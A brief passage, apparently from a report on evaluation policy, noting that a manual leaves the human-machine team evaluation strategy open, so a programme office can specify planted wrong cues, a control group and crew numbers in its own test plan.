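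The manual requires a strategy for evaluating the human-machine team but leaves its contents largely open. A programme office can therefore already specify the planted wrong cues, the group without the cue and the number of crews in its own test plan.
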